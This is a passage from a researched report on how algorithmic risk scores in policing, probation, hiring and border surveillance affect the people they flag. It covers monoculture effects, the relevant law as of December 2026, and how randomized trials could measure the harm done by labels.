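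These models are also harder to check than ordinary ones. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes checking the predicted risks from checking the assumed treatment effect, and finds the second harder. It suggests repeating the check with effects 10 or 20 percent larger and smaller. A good estimate of untreated risk can even look bad when it is compared with outcomes after treatment, as the helpful court's model did. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that such a model can stay the same through retraining, if each new version also estimates untreated risk, without having the lowest performative risk, which is the model's average error on the outcomes that follow its use.

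Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argue that it is an overstatement to call prediction models futile or harmful because they don't estimate causes. They say a clinical model is meant to give the probability of an outcome, and it can do so using facts that don't cause that outcome. This is a fair defence of a forecast that a hospital uses to plan how many beds it needs, but a much weaker defence of a score that decides who gets a bed.

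### Which assumptions hold up against real data

| Assumption | Needed for | What real data show |
|---|---|---|
| The same model always has the same effect | Perdomo and colleagues' definitions | Doubtful: Virginia's judges relied less on their score as the years passed |
| A small change in the model shifts the data only a little | Proof that retraining settles | Unmeasured, and doubtful where categories decide treatment: Kentucky judges treated people one point apart quite differently |
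| Everyone or no one got the treatment before | Van Amsterdam and colleagues' table | False for bail and imprisonment, possible for a new programme |
| Effects of the file and of the score add together | Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' results for people far from a cut-off | Tested only with simulated effects |
| A prediction affects everyone alike | Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula | Doubtful: several studies found that labels affected some groups more than others |
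| The records contain everything that influenced the decision | Imai and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues | Plausible in Utah, less so in lending, and impossible to confirm in either |

The claim that acting on a prediction can change its outcome has better support than any of these assumptions. Peruvian borrowers lost credit after accidental downgrades, and children in Colorado had fewer injuries when child-protection teams could see a risk score. The effects of repeated retraining are much less certain, because the tests by Perdomo and colleagues used simulated reactions. Chicago's police list may have created a real feedback loop, but nobody evaluated the later versions, which counted people's own arrests.

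## AI systems that score individuals now, and how to test them for label effects

Most of the labels studied so far came from points systems or fairly simple statistical models, and institutions mostly applied them to people already in their files. Newer systems draw on much more data and can flag people who have no file. The older scores are also still spreading. According to a 2019 estimate that Liu and colleagues cite, more than 60 percent of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools.

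### Drivers whom the Border Patrol flags

The US Border Patrol runs a network of cameras that record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose movements look unusual. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, drew on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. They report that drivers have attracted suspicion for using backcountry roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. Agents review the flags and ask local police to stop some of the cars. The officer finds a traffic offence to justify the stop, so the driver doesn't learn about the flag. Alek Schott of Houston had spent one night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border before a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

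The agency also uses financial data, through units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which 404 Media revealed in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises one case. In May 2026, an analyst told the Montana Highway Patrol that Kyle Olson's financial activity resembled that of drug dealers. An officer stopped Olson, citing an obstructed licence plate. Olson now faces charges of driving under the influence and of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. The agency would not say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants.

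Nobody outside the agency knows how many drivers it has flagged, and former officials disagree about whether the flags find smugglers. One said he found contraband 85 percent of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. Another, from a different sector, knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

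Neither claim is about how a flag affects the person flagged. Some harms are clear from individual cases. Police in Kingsville, Texas, arrested Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying customers' cash payments. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000. But journalists found such cases through court records and lawsuits, so they are weak evidence about the typical flagged driver.

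Secrecy also makes a proper study nearly impossible. If the police report gives speeding as the reason for stopping a flagged driver, a researcher relying on it will count that driver as unflagged. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a tool called ELITE, made by Palantir, which maps people the agency may deport and attaches a confidence score to each address. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an officer's testimony that he used ELITE to choose where to carry out a raid. The officer did not know what data the recommendations came from. A wrong score affects whoever lives at the address.

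### Britain's homicide research and the scores already in use

In April 2025 the Guardian reported that the British government was building a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. The Ministry of Justice published the research that December. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) used records of 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015. Their models predicted whether each person would be convicted of serious non-sexual violence in the following nine years, as 4.2 percent were. About one in five of the men flagged by the best model, and one in 15 of the women, were later convicted of such violence.

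Nobody acts on these scores. The Ministry of Justice (2023) wrote in reply to a freedom of information request that they would not be used on individuals and that it had no plans to give them to the police. *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, by the campaign group Statewatch, quotes internal documents the group obtained that mention "future operationalisation". It also says that a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses. The published study used local police records for only about 23,000 people, all with convictions. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agreement can cover more people than a study uses, and someone with a conviction may also be in police files as a victim.

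The research is more likely to change existing scores than to produce a separate list of future killers. Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison behaviour to the probation service's violence score, because men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. But if a rough wing makes a man more likely to fight, the decision to put him there will raise his score. Setchi and colleagues also concede that their models do not account for staff already supervising the riskiest people more closely. Good supervision may have hidden how dangerous some people were.

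Prison and probation staff use the OASys scoring system, whose results can influence bail, sentencing, the choice of prison and access to courses. Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* reports that staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, and that the database held more than seven million scores. An official evaluation found that people reoffended significantly less than OASys predicted, and that OASys ranked Black offenders less accurately than white ones. Several prisoners told Statewatch that assessors had entered the wrong offence or an unfounded gang label, and that they could not get the record corrected. Their accounts don't show how common such errors are. The ministry planned to replace OASys with a new tool in 2026.

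The Ministry of Justice's July 2025 announcement, *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, describes another score, based on factors such as a prisoner's age and previous violence in custody. Officers can use it to intervene early or move people between wings. The announcement gives no results for the prisoners who are moved, although the evidence from American prisons suggests that where people serve their sentences can affect whether they reoffend.

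### Language models as risk assessors

Language models can forecast reoffending directly, but the early results are poor. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, report that Mallari and colleagues found such models generally did worse than other methods. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a model's forecasts added nothing to what ordinary facts about a group of defendants already predicted. This was a hard test because those facts predicted little either.

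Models predict better when they are given new text. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) found that a language model's measurements of written exchanges in a low-security correctional facility helped to predict who would reoffend. Britain's prisons already use language analysis to find plots and contraband on seized phones, and had applied it to 8.6 million messages by July 2025, but they do not use it to score reoffending. Scoring what people write could change what they write. A former prisoner told Statewatch that others had warned him against talking honestly in his OASys assessment because he could be refused parole as a result.

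None of these studies measured what happened to people because of a score. Even the evidence on accuracy is thin. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2026), a systematic review, rated 82 percent of the studies it covered at high risk of bias and found that only 8 percent had tested their model on outside data.

| System | What it scores | Who acts on it | Public evidence of effects on people scored |
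|---|---|---|---|
| Border Patrol flags | Routes and financial activity | Federal agents, local police | Individual stops, searches and arrests |
| ELITE | Whether someone is at an address | Immigration officers | Individual raids |
| UK serious violence models | Chance of a conviction within nine years | Nobody | None, as nobody uses the scores |
| OASys | Chance of reoffending | Courts, prisons, probation | Complaints, with no comparison group |
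| UK prison violence predictor | Threat of violence in custody | Prison officers | None published |

### What scale changes

A model shared by many institutions can repeat the same mistake at all of them, whereas a biased official affects only the people whose cases he handles. Suppose ten institutions each assess the same 100 people and wrongly mark 10 of them as high-risk. If they all use one model, the same 10 people get all ten marks and the other 90 get none. If they use ten models that err independently, about 65 people get at least one mark, but almost nobody gets more than three.

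Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many institutions algorithmic monoculture. Whether it is worse than using different models depends on how the label causes harm. Someone who needs a loan can put up with three refusals if a fourth bank approves it, so independent errors are better for borrowers. But if a single police stop can lead to an arrest record, ten different models would put many more people at risk than one shared model.

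The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job produced a recommendation, or none, based on their play. Some employers shared a model. Pymetrics also stored the results for 330 days and could reuse them, so one bad session could count against a person for most of a year. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any. If each model had rejected half of its applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.1 percent.

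Some of those people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would have happened if everyone had applied for every job, and found that each applicant would have got at least one recommendation. They also compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, whose rejections looked independent of one another. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be similarly qualified, so employers had less reason to agree about them. The Bommasani study stops at the recommendation, and nobody followed the rejected people to see how long they stayed out of work.

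Language models could produce the same pattern even if firms don't share a vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that shared biases also make some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere.

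Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is overstated. If three people apply for two jobs, one ends up without a job however many algorithms the employers use. A shared model changes who misses out but not how many do. The argument works when the number of jobs is fixed, but banks can refuse everyone below a cut-off and police can stop every car a system flags. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under a variety of algorithms than under a shared one.

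Scale also makes labels easier to copy. Britain's justice ministry plans a single digital identity for each offender, which would link records across courts, prisons and probation. This could reunite records split by a misspelt name, but it could also carry an unfounded gang label from one prison into every later decision. Copies outside official systems are even harder to correct. Tau and Burke obtained chat logs in which border agents and Texas deputies shared drivers' home addresses and social media profiles, and at least one participant had set the messages to delete automatically.

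Institutions may also retrain models on outcomes that their own labels influenced. Zhang and Coston examined whether language models account for this influence when they write the code for a risk model. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems in child welfare, healthcare and employment, in which earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. The task was to estimate each person's risk if no one intervened.

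| Share of answers whose code handled the problem, with no hint | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The newer models' answers often mentioned the problem. In child welfare, 57 percent mentioned it in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99 to 100 percent of the code was correct. The study didn't involve deployed systems. But if many agencies use the same few models to write their scoring tools, the tools may all have the same flaw, and analysts may not catch it. In an experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues that Zhang and Coston cite, expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86 percent of choices.

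Finally, scoring everyone means scoring people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million drivers carry contraband, and that a system flags 80 percent of them and 1 percent of the others. It flags 800 smugglers and 9,990 innocent people, so 93 percent of the flagged drivers are innocent. To be right 85 percent of the time, as the former agent said he was, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent driver in 7,000.

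| Effect of scale | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One model's errors repeat | The same applicants fail across many employers | Longer unemployment, later offending |
| Labels spread between databases | Agencies share and link records | That copies do more harm than the original |
| Models retrain on their own effects | Language models often write code that ignores past decisions | A harmful loop in a deployed system |
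| People with no offence get flags | Police stop and search innocent drivers | That a flag affects them as a first conviction would |

### The law as of December 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Because of the word "solely", it would probably also allow a score that a probation officer weighs alongside other evidence. The Act's preamble also exempts tools that predict where illegal goods are, for example from known trafficking routes. The operators of a European system like the Border Patrol's could therefore argue that it is exempt because it scores journeys, not people.

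The other ban covers social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to dealing with a label's consequences, but a regulator would judge the treatment and would not have to find out how people fared afterwards.

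The Act classes most permitted scoring in credit, hiring, education and policing as high-risk. Developers must meet standards for data, accuracy and human oversight, and keep monitoring performance once a system is in use. Public bodies must assess likely harms to fundamental rights before they first use such a system. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. These duties were set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

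In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, people have the right to human review and to contest the result. On the same day the court ruled that credit agencies may not keep information about a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. SCHUFA had kept it for three years, while the register kept it for six months.

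In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions if people are told about them, can contest them and can ask for a human to step in. The Ministry of Justice also has an ethics framework, described in its *Principles to Practice* (2025), which covers explainability, accountability and fairness.

The United States has no general federal law on scoring individuals. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and people can dispute errors in their credit files. Employment regulators check whether any group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. In the pymetrics data, the overall rates met that standard, at 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed to meet it for Black applicants. New York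 City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. Drivers flagged by the Border Patrol have less protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have little claim to privacy in their bank records. A White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to test high-impact AI and monitor it for adverse effects, though agencies can grant waivers.

None of these rules requires an institution to compare labelled people with similar unlabelled people. A score can pass an accuracy check and a bias audit, and have a human reviewer, and still make everyone it flags worse off.

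### A procedure for measuring the effect

A probation service might score people from 0 to 100 and flag those at 70 or above for weekly visits. To measure what the flag does, it needs records from the first day. These should include the score the officer saw, the model version, the category, any override and the reason for it, the treatment the person got, and who else received the label. The service can't reconstruct these later, because a newer model might give the same person a different score.

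The simplest test is to hide the flag for a random share of the people who qualify for it. Their officers would supervise them as they would have done without a scoring system. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because, without a score, officials would usually rely on their own judgement or a simple rule. If the software leaves a visible gap where the flag should be, officers will guess that the person qualified for it. If one officer handles both groups, weekly visits to people whose flags are shown may also take time away from those whose flags are hidden. Assigning whole offices at random avoids this but requires more people in the study, since those supervised by the same office tend to have similar outcomes.

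A more cautious service could limit the lottery to people near the cut-off. Everyone scoring 75 or above would keep the flag, nobody below 65 would get it, and chance would decide for those in between. This would measure the flag's effect only on people near the cut-off, who are the group affected if the service moves it.

Neither version separates the effect of the word "high-risk" from the effect of the visits. To do that, the service needs to assign people at random to get both the flag and the visits, only the flag, only the visits, or neither. If people with only the flag do worse than people with neither, the cause must be how others react to the label.

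Wages, hospital admissions, evictions and deaths are better main outcomes than arrests and missed appointments, which are subject to detection effects. The service should still collect arrest data and confidential self-reports, and count days in custody. It should name its main outcome in advance, because testing ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level gives a 40 percent chance of at least one statistically significant result even if the label affects none of them.

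Labels should also expire. If a service randomly assigns flags to last one year or two, it can learn whether the second year does any good. Every copy of a flag must expire on time, or some people in the one-year group will still be labelled. Deletion can conflict with research, and Setchi and colleagues complain that strict police retention rules left them with much less data than they expected. They suggest keeping anonymised records on servers that operational staff can't reach, so that labels would expire in practice but researchers could still study them.

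### How many people the test needs

For a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p and q:

people per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

If 30 percent of unflagged people reoffend and the flag raises that rate to 35 percent, the sample-size formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 people per group. A large probation service could find the 2,740 people needed for the two groups quite quickly.

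Overrides raise the number of people needed. If officers ignore a quarter of the flags, the gap shrinks to 3.75 points and each group needs about 2,420 people. Rare outcomes raise the number further. To detect a rise from 4.5 to 5.5 percent in serious violence among men, Britain's justice ministry would need about 7,450 men in each group and, by its researchers' definition, nine years.

Without a lottery, the service could use a regression discontinuity at its cut-off. This design estimates a trend on each side as well as the jump between them, so it needs four times as many people as a lottery, or about 5,500 on each side, if scores are spread evenly and the trends are straight. If only a fifth of all scores fall close enough to the cut-off to be useful, the service would need to score 55,000 people. Wisconsin's study of dropout warnings was inconclusive partly for this reason.

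### Objections to withholding a flag

The most serious objection is that somebody may get hurt. If a man whose flag the lottery had hidden killed someone, the victim's family could fairly ask why it was hidden. The service can exclude the highest scorers and anyone who has made a specific threat, and have an independent committee stop the trial if the unflagged group does clearly worse. The objection also assumes that the flag prevents violence, which the trial would test. Intensive supervision in Philadelphia sent more people to jail without reducing new offences. These replies are good enough for ordinary reoffending but less convincing for a flag meant to prevent murder, because a mistake there can't be undone.

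When a flag brings help, the worry is instead that a lottery deprives some people of it. In the Colorado child-protection trial, children whose caseworkers could not see the score had more hospital admissions for injuries than children whose caseworkers could. That was a real harm, though nobody knew beforehand which group would do better, and caseworkers could still investigate any family they were worried about. Where places are scarce, as in Kentucky's job programme, some people will miss out anyway, and choosing by lottery is at least as fair as choosing by a one-point difference in score.

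A lottery for flags can treat two people with the same record differently, and some people object to this. Similar people are already treated differently when they score a point apart on either side of a cut-off, or when their cases go to a strict rather than a lenient judge. A service can still reduce the unfairness by using the lottery only to spare some people a burdensome flag that the rules call for, never to impose one on someone below the cut-off.

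Consent is a harder problem. Institutions rarely ask people before scoring them, but that doesn't entitle researchers to link their wages and hospital records without asking. If the service asks, those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and everyone it asks learns that the score exists. An ethics board could approve the use of anonymised records after a public announcement, with a right to opt out. People who already distrust the police may reasonably find that inadequate.

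Others argue that testing a system lends it respectability. Zhang and Coston stress that validity alone does not make a model fit for use, and they cite Wang and colleagues' argument that developers should have to justify using predictions to make decisions about people. A trial can't settle whether the Border Patrol may search a driver because of where he spent the night. If the courts find such stops unconstitutional, they should end the practice even if the drivers turn out to suffer no lasting harm.
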